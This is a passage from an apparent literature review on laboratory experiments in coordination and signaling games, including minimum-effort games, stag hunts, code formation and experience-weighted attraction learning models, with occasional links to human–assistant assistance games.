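By the last round, 16 of the 18 groups of non-friends in the first study were at the lowest effort. Groups with higher cohesion generally did better, and an independent laboratory found the same pattern in a preregistered replication with 69 groups. The statistical model predicts that the chance of ending at the lowest effort falls from about 93% for a group with a cohesion of 1 to less than 12% for a group with a cohesion of 7. The prediction for a cohesion of 7 is less reliable because the most cohesive group in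 the first study scored only 5.5.

Close and distant groups became about equally good at matching one another's efforts, but they reached different equilibria. Players' reported expectations of the group's lowest effort accounted for about 56% of the link between cohesion and effort. Caring about the others' earnings accounted for another 27%, but only because people who cared more also expected higher effort. The evidence is correlational, so friends might succeed because of something else they have in common, although similarity in age, background, attitudes and a dozen other traits did not explain the result.

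Friends might also have planned to split their winnings. To see how much this could matter, the researchers told groups of strangers that their earnings might be pooled and divided equally. When pooling was certain, average minimum effort was 2.73 out of 5. It was slightly below 2.5 when the chance of pooling was 80%, and barely above 1 when it was 50%.

The result for certain pooling is relevant well beyond friendship because everyone receives the same payoff, as a human and an assistant do in an assistance game. Each player bears only a quarter of the cost of their own extra effort, so a step that costs the group 50 points costs that player 12.5. The step is worthwhile if the chance that the other three will match it is above about 21%, compared with 83% without pooling. Sharing a reward makes coordination easier, but these groups still got less than halfway from the worst equilibrium to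 the best.

### Taking a good precedent into a new game

People who have learned to coordinate in one game might do better in the next. Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, tested this by changing a single payoff, T. Two players who both cooperated earned 20 each, and two who both refused earned 10 each. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned T. The game is a stag hunt when T is 10 or 15 and a prisoner's dilemma when T is 25 or 30.

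Fourteen groups of ten played about 90 rounds each, changing partners within the group. After every round, a die roll gave the sequence a 5/6 chance of continuing, so full cooperation was an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in each of the three stages.

| Order of games | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt | 99% | 7% | 100% |
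| Stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| Dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma | 10% | 63% | 12% |

These groups had cooperated almost perfectly, but they stopped as soon as refusing became more profitable. A good precedent never carried over into the dilemma, though years of trust-building would be hard to simulate in 30 rounds. Bad precedents were nearly as weak. Only two groups carried low cooperation from one game into the other, and both played the versions with T at 15 and 25, where the payoffs changed least.

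In the third row, the same players who had cooperated 11% of the time did so 99% of the time once the payoffs changed. This is encouraging for people stuck in a bad equilibrium, because neither the players' history nor their characters prevented them from recovering. The new payoffs made cooperation safer, and everyone saw the new table, in a different color, at the same moment. As with the bonus, people may also have used the visible change as a signal of when to try again.

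Precedents carry over better when the new game is also a coordination game. Duffy and Fehr cite experiments in which groups that had played efficiently in a critical-mass game or a median-effort game later did better in a minimum-effort game. They also cite Knez and Camerer, who found that success in a minimum-effort game increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. So the failure in the table is not universal, but past success is a poor substitute for incentives when one partner can gain by letting the other down.

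### Is coordination failure common?

In *Behavioral Game Theory*, Camerer (2003) concluded from the laboratory evidence that coordination failure is common. Devetag and Ortmann replied that there are many ways to engineer success. Both conclusions can be true, because failure is common in large groups that can't talk, leave or see one another's choices, and success becomes much more common when experimenters relax those conditions.

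The main disagreement is over which conditions are normal, and Devetag and Ortmann have the better case for pairs. But a list of successful interventions can make failure look easier to fix than it is. Restarting the game did not help Brandts and Cooper's firms, growing the group failed in several of Weber's sessions, and every manager who controlled the growth got it wrong the first time.

Most of these methods prevent bad equilibria but have not been shown to help groups leave them. Free choice of partners and growing the group from a pair both began in the first round, before the group had a bad history to overcome. The bonus experiment is the main evidence that people can leave a bad equilibrium after settling into it. Engineering success also requires someone outside the group who can raise everyone's pay or decide who joins.

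### What two partners can do by themselves

Two people with no organizer can't raise their own bonus, and they can't start as a smaller group and grow. Talking is their most promising option. Two-way messages worked in the stag hunt even between people who had just met, and fixed partners can later check whether the other person kept their word. A player can also try the better action without announcing it, if the partner will see it and enough rounds remain to recover the loss.

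In a pair, a player who excludes a low player has no one else to play with. In the game of Riedl and colleagues, that player then earns nothing. A threat to leave is therefore credible only if the player has an alternative, such as another partner or a way to do the job alone.

Partners can also agree to split whatever they earn. In the 1,000/800 stag hunt, a round in which one hunts stag and the other hare would then pay 400 each. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, stag is the better choice when

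1,000p + 400(1 − p) > 400p + 800(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 0.4, half the original hurdle of 0.8. Hunting hare together is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone now lowers both payoffs from 800 to 400. The promise has to be believable, too, since a 50% chance of sharing did almost nothing for Gächter and colleagues' groups.

A pair might also copy the useful part of the bonus by agreeing on a moment to change, such as the start of a new project. The failed restarts suggest that a fresh start is not enough unless both partners know what to do differently. Partners can explain the change easily when the better action already has a name they both understand.

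## Experiments in which partners must learn a shared code

A person with a new assistant may have only a few commands or gestures and no idea how the assistant will interpret them. Economists and philosophers use signaling games to study how partners build a code in this situation. In these games, two people have to give meaning to signals that have none at first.

One player, the sender, sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both earn a reward if the action suits the state. The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in 1969 with an example from the American Revolution. A church sexton uses the number of lanterns he hangs in the tower to tell Paul Revere whether British soldiers are staying home, setting out by land or setting out by sea.

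Signaling games are closer to assistance than effort games are. In the stag hunt and the minimum-effort game, both players know all the payoffs, but each is unsure whether the partner will take a risk. In a signaling game, one player knows what would help and the other has to act on it. Several codes would work equally well, but both players have to use the same one. The faster guarantee for assistance games requires the human and the assistant to agree on a code beforehand, and these experiments show how long people take to invent a much simpler one.

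### The simplest signaling game

The simplest version has two equally likely states, 1 and 2, and two signals, A and B. The receiver guesses the state, and each player earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows each player's average earnings.

| | Receiver takes A for state 1 and B for state 2 | Receiver takes A for state 2 and B for state 1 | Receiver ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
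| Sender uses A for state 1 and B for state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sender uses A for state 2 and B for state 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sender ignores the state | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two cells with a 1 are perfect codes, and nothing in the payoffs favors one over the other. The bottom right cell is the uninformative equilibrium. The receiver ignores the signals because they carry no information, and the sender has no reason to make them informative because the receiver ignores them.

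The uninformative equilibrium is easier to leave than the hare equilibrium of the stag hunt. A player who switches to stag alone loses 800 points, but a sender who starts using A for state 1 and B for state 2 loses nothing, and the receiver can learn from the signals. Skyrms explains in *Signals* that evolutionary models do not end up at the uninformative equilibrium when the states are equally likely.

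Two people who keep the same partner and see the true state after each round could have a perfect code from round 2. Suppose the sender sees state 1 and sends A. Whatever the receiver guesses, both then know that A went with state 1, and they can treat this as a precedent. But if both change after a wrong guess, the receiver now takes A to mean state 1 while the sender has switched to B for state 1, so they fail again. If both switch after every failure, they can keep failing forever.

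### How quickly groups agree on a code

Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games*, ran this game with groups of six senders and six receivers, who changed partners in each of 20 rounds. A correct action gave both players a 70% chance of winning $1. After each round, everyone saw which states the senders had faced and which signals they had sent.

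*Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of such experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), reports the results for 15 groups. Receivers chose correctly 48% of the time in round 1, no better than chance. This rose to 74% in round 10 and 95% in round 20, and 11 groups made no mistakes in the last round. The groups could have learned faster if everyone had adopted whichever signal senders had used most often for state 1. The survey suggests that new teams might benefit from learning general principles like this one for turning precedents into codes.

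Groups made much less progress in 20 rounds when the experimenters removed the shared history. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues also showed players only their own pair's results, but let them play 60 rounds. In the four groups where the states were equally likely, most players were using a common code by round 30. At the end, about 80% of guesses were correct. Few groups coordinated perfectly, partly because some players stuck to signals or guesses that didn't fit everyone else's. One sender, for example, used the same signal for both states even though all the receivers were following the same code.

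A fixed pair has an easier task than these groups because each player has to agree with only one other person and has seen every round. The results for groups therefore probably understate how fast two people could solve the same game.

People took longer to form conventions when they had more information in Mohan and Biro's *Experimental Emergence of Conventions in Humans*. Pairs played a color-matching game that other researchers had designed for baboons. Mohan and Biro varied the instructions, whether players could see their partner's screen, and how much experience players had.

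Cochran and Barrett (2020), in *How signaling conventions are established*, examined how individual players adjust. In the game with two states and two signals, about 90% of players who had their first success made the same choice the next time they faced the same state or signal. Players usually kept a choice that had worked until it failed several times in a row. This habit protects a code from an occasional mistake by either partner. It also makes partners less likely to keep switching at the same time forever, because they rarely give up their choices in the same round.

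### Partial codes

Groups did worse when the game had more states, when one state was much more common than the other, or when the number of signals didn't match the number of states. The table covers groups of 12 with changing partners. The 1998 figure counts only groups that made no mistakes in the last round, while the other figures include groups that came close to the best code.

| Experiment | States | Signals | How often the states occur | Groups that succeeded |
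|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blume, DeJong and colleagues | 2 | 2 | Equally | 11 of 15 |
| Cochran and Barrett | 2 | 2 | Equally | 7 of 8 |
| Cochran and Barrett | 2 | 3 | Equally | 6 of 8 |
| Cochran and Barrett | 2 | 6 | Equally | 5 of 8 |
| Bruner and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 70% and 30% | 7 of 8 |
| Bruner and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 90% and 10% | 4 of 8 |
| Bruner and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Equally | 3 of 10 |
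| Cochran and Barrett | 3 | 2 | Equally | 3 of 12 |

With three states and three signals, there are six perfect codes. Players can also settle on a partial code, which distinguishes some states but not others. Suppose the sender uses A for states 1 and 2, and either B or C for state 3. The receiver guesses state 1 after A and state 3 after B or C. The receiver is right two thirds of the time, compared with one third for blind guessing, and neither player can do better by changing alone.

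A pair can escape this partial code without doing worse in the meantime. The sender can reserve C for state 2, in which the pair was failing anyway, and the receiver can learn from the failures what C now means. That may be one reason why none of Bruner and colleagues' ten groups settled on a partial code. The seven that missed a perfect code hadn't settled on any code. Most did better than chance, and players still seemed to be improving after 60 rounds, so more time might have solved their miscoordination.

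#### When one state is rare

Unequal states make it more tempting to ignore the signals. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who always guesses it is right 90% of the time, and a perfect code can add only ten percentage points. Suppose senders send B with probability a in state 2 and with probability b in state 1. After seeing B, the receiver should guess state 2 only if

0.1 × a > 0.9 × b

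so B has to be more than nine times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. With a 70/30 split, it has to be only about 2.3 times as likely, and with equal states any difference is enough.

One of Bruner and colleagues' groups shows how demanding this is. In the last ten rounds, its senders sent the second signal every time the rare state occurred, but also 18% of the time in the common state. The signal was only 5.5 times as likely in the rare state as in the common one, so receivers did better to ignore it. Receivers who saw it guessed the common state 60% of the time. One of the six senders could have produced roughly this pattern by always sending that signal. A receiver with one consistent partner wouldn't have this problem.

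Another group with the 90/10 split ended up in an uninformative equilibrium. Players learned the frequencies only by playing, and each sender could expect to see the rare state only six times in 60 rounds, so senders had little chance to practise signaling it. A receiver who is right nine times out of ten may also dismiss the errors as bad luck, which is much harder to do when right only half the time.

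#### When there are too few signals

With three states and two signals, even the best code fails a third of the time. Only three of Cochran and Barrett's 12 groups came close to it, and playing 90 rounds instead of 60 didn't help.

The habit of giving up after repeated failures probably explains this. In one of the best codes, the sender uses A for state 1 and B for the other two, and the receiver guesses state 2 after B. That guess is wrong half the time. A receiver who drops a guess after two failures in a row will drop this one after six uses on average, although no other response to B would do better. The sender fails every time state 3 occurs and is tempted to change the code too.

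A human in an assistance game faces the same problem when they have more possible preferences than messages. The three groups that succeeded had all built nearly perfect codes in two earlier games that day. They may have understood that no code could work every time, or they may have been good at these games.

#### When interests differ

Partial codes also form when the sender sometimes prefers to hide the truth from the receiver. In *Evolution of communication with partial common interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues had groups play a three-state game with shared interests for 20 rounds, then changed the payoffs for 40 more. The new payoffs gave senders in the first two states less reason to reveal which one they were in. Play tended towards a code that identified the third state but didn't distinguish between the other two. A human and an assistant who share a reward don't have this reason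 to stop at a partial code.

### Fixed pairs and costly signals

In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) had 152 people in Trento build codes with a fixed partner for 60 rounds. Each player assigned a string of letters to every figure on the screen, such as a circle with a dot inside. In each round, the computer picked a sender and a figure. If the players' strings for that figure matched, each earned 10 points, and the sender paid a few points for the letters. After a failure, each player saw the other's string for that figure. The experiment began with two or three figures and added more later.

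By the last round, 28 of 57 pairs had a common code. This standard was strict, since a pair had to agree on every figure that had come up. Only 5 of the 19 pairs with just two or three letters to use succeeded, though chance could explain why they did worse than pairs with more letters (p = 0.07). Even the pairs with more letters succeeded far less often than fixed pairs in the minimum-effort game, 86% of which reached the best equilibrium.

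Many pairs failed even though they saw exactly where their codes differed. If each player adopts the other's string, they swap strings and still disagree. Pairs in which one player made most of the changes agreed on more figures and needed fewer changes overall.

In *Economic Laboratory Experiment on Horn's rule* (De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2008), a sender could only send a message or stay silent. The 114 participants played several games of 20 rounds, with the same partner throughout each game. One state occurred 75% of the time. In the basic game, each player gained 4 points for a correct guess and lost 11 for a wrong one. The sender lost 2 points for sending the message in some games and no points in others.

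Two codes work perfectly in this game. The sender can send the message in the rare state, at an average cost of 0.5 points per round, or in the common state, at an average cost of 1.5. The more expensive code is still an equilibrium, because a sender who switches codes alone will mislead the receiver. Most pairs communicated successfully, and when the message had a cost, they mostly used it for the rare state. When it was free, more of them used it for the common state. In two sessions, players moved from games with free messages to games with costly ones, and most adopted the cheaper code.

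These pairs communicated despite the uneven states, while a 90/10 split prevented half of the groups that faced it from doing so. One reason may be that receivers lost so many points by ignoring the message. In the basic game, a receiver who always guessed the common state would earn 0.25 points per round on average, compared with 4 under a perfect code. The fixed partner and the milder imbalance probably helped too, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

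### Codes that don't extend to new things or new people

A code can work well for a pair until their task changes. In Selten and Warglien's experiment, some pairs built compositional codes, in which each letter stands for one feature. If R means circle, S triangle, M dot and Z cross, then RM means a circle with a dot, and a partner who has never seen SZ can work out that it means a triangle with a cross. Other pairs gave each figure an arbitrary string, which worked just as well while the figures stayed the same.

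In a later session, 17 pairs faced 36 new figures that each appeared only once. The five pairs with compositional codes averaged 635 points, and the other 12 averaged 211. Each of the five outscored all of the other 12. Players had known that new figures were coming, which gave them a good reason to look for a compositional code, but most pairs did not find one.

People who can speak freely also build codes. In a 2003 experiment that Blume, Lai and Lim describe, Weber and Camerer gave both members of each pair the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one player described eight of them in order, and the other had to pick them out. Both earned more the faster they finished. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 95 by round 10 and 48 by round 20. One pair began with a long description of three people looking at charts on two computers and ended up just saying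 "PowerPoint".

After round 20, the manager from one pair had to describe pictures to both their old partner and a newcomer from another pair. The average time rose to 130 seconds. In the last five of the ten rounds after this merger, it was still 61 seconds, compared with 52 in the last five rounds before it. Even the old partner became slower at first. Groups that started with three people were as fast as pairs, so group size didn't cause the slowdown.

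Players expected the merged groups to average 69 seconds, but the groups averaged 86. Newcomers also rated their new manager as less competent than their old one, although the two managers had simply learned different names for the same pictures. A person who changes assistants after building up a private shorthand could likewise mistake the new assistant's unfamiliarity with it for incompetence.

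Letting the partner reply also helps. In earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, people described unfamiliar shapes to a partner, and their descriptions became shorter when the partner could also speak.

### How an assistance game differs

A signal in a signaling game is useful only for informing the receiver, whereas the human's action in an assistance game also produces value directly. For example, a human who makes two staples to show the robot still has the staples, whatever the robot does next.

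This makes a code easier to start. People who want staples tend to make staples, so an assistant can guess what the action means before the two have any history. But the human may have to give up some immediate value to send a clearer signal, as in the office-supplies game. Signals also had costs in Selten and Warglien's and De Jaegher and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments don't test whether people make such trades well, because a signal cost the same whatever the sender wanted to say.

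Most of these experiments also gave players more feedback than the assistant gets in the 2026 game. Players usually learned the true state after each round, while the assistant learns only the reward. With two states this makes no difference, since a wrong guess reveals that the other state was true. With ten possible preferences, a wrong guess can leave nine open, so an assistant may need many more rounds to learn what an action means.

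The human also lacks a piece of information, and it is the same one in both games. Meidinger (2018), in *Cooperation and evolution of meaning in senders-receivers games*, points out that senders don't know how the receiver would have responded to a signal they didn't send. Even if they know what every response would be worth, they may not know what another signal would have earned them. They have to try it to find out, and an assistant that is still learning may respond differently the next time.

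## Experience-weighted attraction and other models of how people learn

A player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag earns the usual 800 points, but would have earned 1,000 by hunting stag. The player can't learn this from the 800 points alone, and has to look at what the partner did and work out the forgone payoff, which is what the other action would have earned. Economists have built several models of how people learn in repeated games, which differ most on how much people attend to forgone payoffs.

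### Repeating what paid, or replying to the partner

In reinforcement learning, people repeat actions that have earned high payoffs. Each action has a score, and after every round the player adds the payoff to the score of the action they took. Actions with higher scores become more likely. A reinforcement learner doesn't need to know the payoffs or see the partner, so a hare player learns the same thing whether the partner hunted stag or hare. *Learning under limited information* (Chen and Khoroshilov, 2003) mentions a common complaint about these models, that such a learner may not settle on the best action even after a very long time.

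In belief learning, people predict their partner's next action from the partner's past actions, then choose the best reply. The standard version, weighted fictitious play, gives recent rounds more weight. Suppose a partner has played stag, then hare, then stag, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. The weights are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the estimated chance of stag is 1.81/2.71, or 67%. In the 1,000/800 stag hunt, this player would hunt hare, because stag is the better choice only when that chance is above 80%. A belief learner's own past actions don't affect the estimate.

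### The EWA model

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two ideas in one model, experience-weighted attraction or EWA. Each action has an attraction, A, which the player updates after round t:

N(t) = ρ × N(t − 1) + 1

A(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × A(t − 1) + weight × payoff] / N(t)

The weight is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action, whose payoff is the forgone one. The attractions then determine the next choice. In a stag hunt,

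chance of stag = 1 / (1 + e^(λ × (hare's attraction − stag's attraction)))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the weight on forgone payoffs. At 0 the player ignores them, and at 1 they count as much as money actually earned.
- φ sets how quickly old attractions fade. At 1 they don't fade, and at 0 only the last round matters.
- N measures past experience in rounds, and ρ sets how quickly that experience loses its value. If N starts at 1 and ρ is 0.9, N is 1.9 after one round and approaches 10 after many. With φ also at 0.9, a new payoff makes up 53% of the new attraction after the first round but only about 10% in the long run.
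- λ is the player's sensitivity to differences between attractions. At 0 the player chooses at random. At 5, an action that is ahead by 0.2 has a 73% chance of being chosen.

Reinforcement learning is the case where δ and ρ are both 0. N then equals 1 after every round, and an action's attraction is a running total of the payoffs the player has received from it, with older payoffs counting less.

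Belief learning is the case where δ is 1 and ρ equals φ. Each attraction is then a weighted average of what the action would have earned against everything the partner has done. This equals the action's expected payoff under the beliefs of weighted fictitious play. Someone who never thinks about the partner, and only keeps track of what each action would have earned, can therefore behave exactly like someone who forms beliefs.

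The gap between ρ and φ affects how consistently people choose one action. If an action pays 0.8 every round and φ is 0.9, its attraction approaches 0.8 when ρ is also 0.9, but 8 when ρ is 0. Larger attractions create larger differences between actions, so a player with ρ at 0 eventually chooses the favorite action almost every time.

### One round of the stag hunt

Divide the points in the 1,000/800 game by 1,000, so that stag pays 1 if the partner joins in and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays 0.8. Suppose a player starts with an attraction of 0.6 for both actions and therefore has a 50% chance of choosing either. Let N(0) = 1, φ = ρ = 0.9, λ = 5 and δ = 0.5. If this player hunts hare and the partner hunts stag,

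N(1) = 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9

stag's attraction = (0.9 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.9 = 0.547

hare's attraction = (0.9 × 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) / 1.9 = 0.705

and the chance of stag in the next round falls to 0.31. The table gives this chance after each possible round, for three values of δ.

| What happened | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunted stag | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Player hunted stag alone | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
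| Player hunted hare, partner hunted stag | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Both hunted hare | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With δ at 1, only the partner's action matters. With δ at 0, the partner's action matters only to a player who hunted stag.

In the third row, the partner has just hunted stag. A player who gives forgone payoffs full weight becomes more likely to hunt stag too, while a player with δ at 0.5 becomes less likely to, because half of the 1,000 points they missed is less than the 800 they got. Starting from equal attractions, a hare player in this game moves towards stag only if δ is above 0.8. People who underweight forgone payoffs therefore don't follow a partner's lead unless doing so would pay much more than they already get.

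Following a partner isn't enough either. Suppose two players with δ at 1 have just miscoordinated. The one who hunted stag has an 11% chance of hunting it again, and the other has a 63% chance of switching to it. The most likely result, at 56%, is that they swap roles and miscoordinate again. With δ at 0.5, the most likely result is that both hunt hare, at 51%. Either way, they have only a 7 or 8% chance of hunting stag together in the next round.

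The odds are much better if the leader keeps hunting stag whatever happens. A hare player with δ at 1 then has an 88% chance of trying stag at least once in the next two rounds, compared with 49% for a player with δ at 0.5. The player with the lower δ isn't really following the leader, since each missed opportunity makes stag less attractive relative to hare. They try stag because λ is low enough to leave some randomness in their choices, and the leader is also hunting stag when they do.

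### What the estimates show

Camerer and Ho fitted the model to three sets of experimental data, using the first 70% of the observations to estimate the parameters and the rest to test the predictions. Their estimates were generally around 0.5 for δ and between 0.8 and 1 for φ, while those for ρ ranged from 0 to φ. They generally rejected both pure reinforcement learning and pure belief learning in favor of EWA, although belief learning did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

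A δ of 0.5 is well short of the 0.8 needed in the third row of the table. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If hare paid 0.4, a player with a δ of 0.5 would move towards stag after seeing the partner try it. The threshold also depends on where the researcher sets the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding 1 to every original payoff leaves the strategic problem unchanged but raises the threshold from 0.8 to 1.8/2, or 0.9. So an estimate of δ from one game is only a rough guide to whether people will follow a partner's lead in another.

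Camerer and Ho also applied EWA to minimum-effort games, which they call weak-link games, using a small set of data in their chapter *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Games*. A fuller study, *Experience-weighted attraction learning in coordination games*, added median-effort games, allowed for two types of player with different parameters, and let the parameters change over time. Players differed from one another, but their parameters changed only very slightly. If that holds generally, extra rounds give people more evidence about a partner but don't make them much better at using it.

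Minimum-effort games are an awkward test of how people treat forgone payoffs, because players usually saw only the lowest effort in their group. The only player to choose the lowest effort couldn't tell what a higher one would have earned. This rarely matters in large groups. Crawford counted one player alone at the minimum in only ten of the 70 rounds when the large groups in the 1990 experiment first played with costly effort, and in none of the 32 rounds after effort became costly again. In a pair, however, one player is alone at the minimum whenever the two efforts differ.

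A model with this many parameters can fit a lot of data without being right. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong replaced the main parameters with formulas that depend on the player's experience, leaving only λ to estimate. This self-tuning EWA predicted behavior in new games as well as the original did, and reliably better than an equilibrium model in which players make random errors. The researchers also proposed measuring a learning model's value by how much more people would have earned in the experiment if they had followed its recommendations.

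*Functional EWA*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong, tested an earlier version of the model on seven games and then three more, and found a less clear ranking. This version and the original EWA generally predicted best, but one form of reinforcement learning did well in games where players should randomize. Belief learning did worst of the learning models, but still better than the equilibrium model with random errors. That is fairly strong evidence against describing people as playing an equilibrium from the start, whichever learning model is right.

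### How far to trust an estimate of δ

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, generated artificial data from known learning rules and found that all four statistical methods tested had difficulty identifying which rule had produced the data.

The stag hunt table suggests one reason. All three values of δ give exactly the same prediction after both players hunt hare, and all three predict more stag after both hunt stag. The rules make clearly different predictions only after a round of miscoordination. Pairs that coordinate quickly have few such rounds, so their play provides the least evidence about how they learned to coordinate.

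Defenders of EWA can reply that a model may predict well even if its parameters are uncertain, and the tests on held-out data and new games support this. The reply is a good one for forecasting average behavior, but it helps less with predicting whether a person will follow a partner's lead, because that depends on δ itself.

Fitting one set of parameters to people who differ can cause a separate problem. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that it can severely bias estimates towards reinforcement learning and against belief learning. Suppose some people expect the best of every partner and keep hunting stag, while others expect the worst and keep hunting hare. A researcher who treats them all as one average person sees that people repeat their own past actions, and may conclude that they learn only from their own payoffs.

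If this bias affects the usual estimates, then 0.5 is too low. The average could also come from a mix of two kinds of people. If everyone had a δ of 0.5, nobody would follow a lead in the 1,000/800 game, but if half had a δ of 0 and half had a δ of 1, the average would be the same and half would follow. Camerer and Ho allowed for two types of player in coordination games, which only partly solves the problem because people may differ in more ways than two types can capture.

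Belief learning may also have done badly for reasons that have little to do with δ. Researchers usually infer players' beliefs from the history of play, using a formula such as weighted fictitious play. When *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* instead used the beliefs that players reported, the belief model described behavior far better. People may well choose replies to their beliefs but form those beliefs in ways the formula does not capture.

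Some theorists have been unwilling to build on these estimates. *Learning and Equilibrium*, a review of learning in games by Fudenberg and Levine (2009), gave little space to experimental comparisons of learning models, partly for lack of room and partly because of Salmon's and Wilcox's results. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that most people ignore forgone payoffs, though it doesn't establish how many give them enough weight to follow a partner into a riskier action.

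### When players don't know the payoffs

EWA assumes that players can work out what they would have earned from the actions they didn't choose. Chen and Khoroshilov compared learning models in experiments where people knew only their available actions, their past choices and their past earnings.

One set of data came from median-effort games that van Huyck and two colleagues ran in 1996. Groups of five chose among 101 actions for 40 to 75 rounds. The games had two equilibria that paid the same, so they could test whether people would settle on one but not whether they would find the better outcome. The groups' medians always converged quickly, and to the same equilibrium every time. In the other data, pairs shared the cost of producing something that both wanted. Under one rule, a player's cost didn't depend on any demand larger than their own, while under the other it depended on both players'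 demands.

A simple model called payoff assessment competed with EWA and reinforcement learning. Each player keeps an estimate of what every action pays, and updates the estimate for the action just taken:

new estimate = (1 − r) × old estimate + r × payoff

The player then takes the action with the highest estimate, though small random shifts in mood can change the choice. The table shows each model's average squared error on choices it was not fitted to, where 0 means perfect prediction.

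| Data | Random guessing | Payoff assessment | EWA | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing, own cost protected, fixed pairs | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Cost sharing, own cost depends on all, fixed pairs | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Median game, groups of five | 0.99 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.97–0.98 |

Payoff assessment predicted best wherever any model did well. This is only limited evidence against EWA, because Chen and Khoroshilov had to change it. In their version, players guess the forgone payoffs they can't know, and the model has only three parameters, so it no longer includes reinforcement learning as a special case. In the median game, no model did much better than guessing, although predicting the exact action out of 101 is a hard test.

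All three models predicted play in the median game better when a payoff also changed the player's view of similar actions. If action 50 earns a high payoff, for example, the player becomes more inclined to try 48 or 53. People therefore seem to estimate the payoffs of actions they didn't choose, even when nobody tells them. This kind of guessing doesn't help in a game with only two very different actions, such as the stag hunt, where a payoff assessor who hunts hare learns nothing about stag when the partner tries it.

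None of the models worked when each player's cost depended on everyone's demand. When one player experiments, the other's payoff changes, and the other may start experimenting too, so neither gets a clear result. Two partners who are still learning face the same difficulty.

### Slow learners in a 2026 simulation

The two artificial players in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* also started without knowing the payoffs. Each began with a 50% chance of either action. After choosing an action, a player raised its probability p according to the rule

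new p = p + α × (1 − p) × (total earned from this action so far) / (payoff from joint stag × rounds played)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The rule ignores forgone payoffs, and a lone stag hunter who has never succeeded doesn't adjust.

Suppose hunting stag together gives each player a payoff of 4, hunting hare gives 1, and each player starts with a 50% chance of choosing stag. With α at 1, two players who both choose stag in the first round will choose it in every later round, but the chance of that start is only 1 in 4. A player who starts with hare becomes 62.5% likely to choose hare again, which makes a later match on stag less likely. With α at 0.1, the same two events raise the probabilities to only 55% for stag and 51.25% for hare. Slow learners therefore have many more chances to discover the payoff from hunting stag together before either of them gives up on it.

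In 1,000 simulated pairs, fast learners who made no mistakes ended up hunting stag about half the time. This rose to about 90% when both players learned slowly (α of 0.1), and having one slow learner in a pair also helped. Mistakes helped too. Fast learners did best when each player took the wrong action in 20 to 30% of rounds, and slow learners still did well with mistakes in up to about half of their rounds.

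The game was easy in the sense that stag is the better choice whenever the partner is more than 25% likely to choose it, compared with 80% in the 1,000/800 game. The simulated pairs could also play for up to 100,000 rounds, so the results don't show whether slow learners would earn more over 50 rounds.

The paper compares its results with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people played 5,186 rounds with the same payoffs. Players didn't know the payoffs at first, and they moved a mouse on the screen towards the stag or the hare. Both hunted stag in 56% of rounds and hare in 27%, and they chose differently in the other 17%. Unlike the simulated players, each person could watch their partner's mouse and change direction. The results show that people who start without knowing the payoffs often find the good outcome. But the experiment didn't measure how fast each person learned or how many mistakes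 they made, so it doesn't test whether slow learning is the reason.

### Why large groups sink and changing pairs drift

Crawford's explanation of the 1990 experiment assumes only that players learn in simple ways. It starts with the puzzle of why effort fell in the large groups. If everyone else chooses effort 7, a player who drops to 1 loses 60 cents, so nobody should want to start the decline.

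Evolutionary biology offers a possible answer. The player who drops to 1 earns $0.70, but everyone who stays at 7 now earns only $0.10. If effort levels were inherited and those that earned more spread, effort 1 would take over the group, even though the first player to choose it earned less by doing so. But people choose their effort deliberately, so this doesn't give them a reason to drop to 1 in the first place.

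Crawford argued that beliefs do the work of mutations. People don't choose what they expect, and different people draw different conclusions from the same history. In Crawford's model, each player aims for roughly the last minimum, with a random personal error that shrinks as experience accumulates. If there were no errors, the first round's minimum would last forever. With errors, somebody occasionally goes below it. If L players are above the minimum and each has a probability z of going below it in the next round,

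chance that the minimum falls = 1 − (1 − z)^L

With 14 such players and a z of only 0.05, the chance is 51%, compared with 5% for one player. The minimum rises only if everybody ends up above it, which almost never happens in a large group. In the 1990 data, it rose once in 102 rounds. During the first version of the game, it fell in nine of the 13 rounds in which it could still fall.

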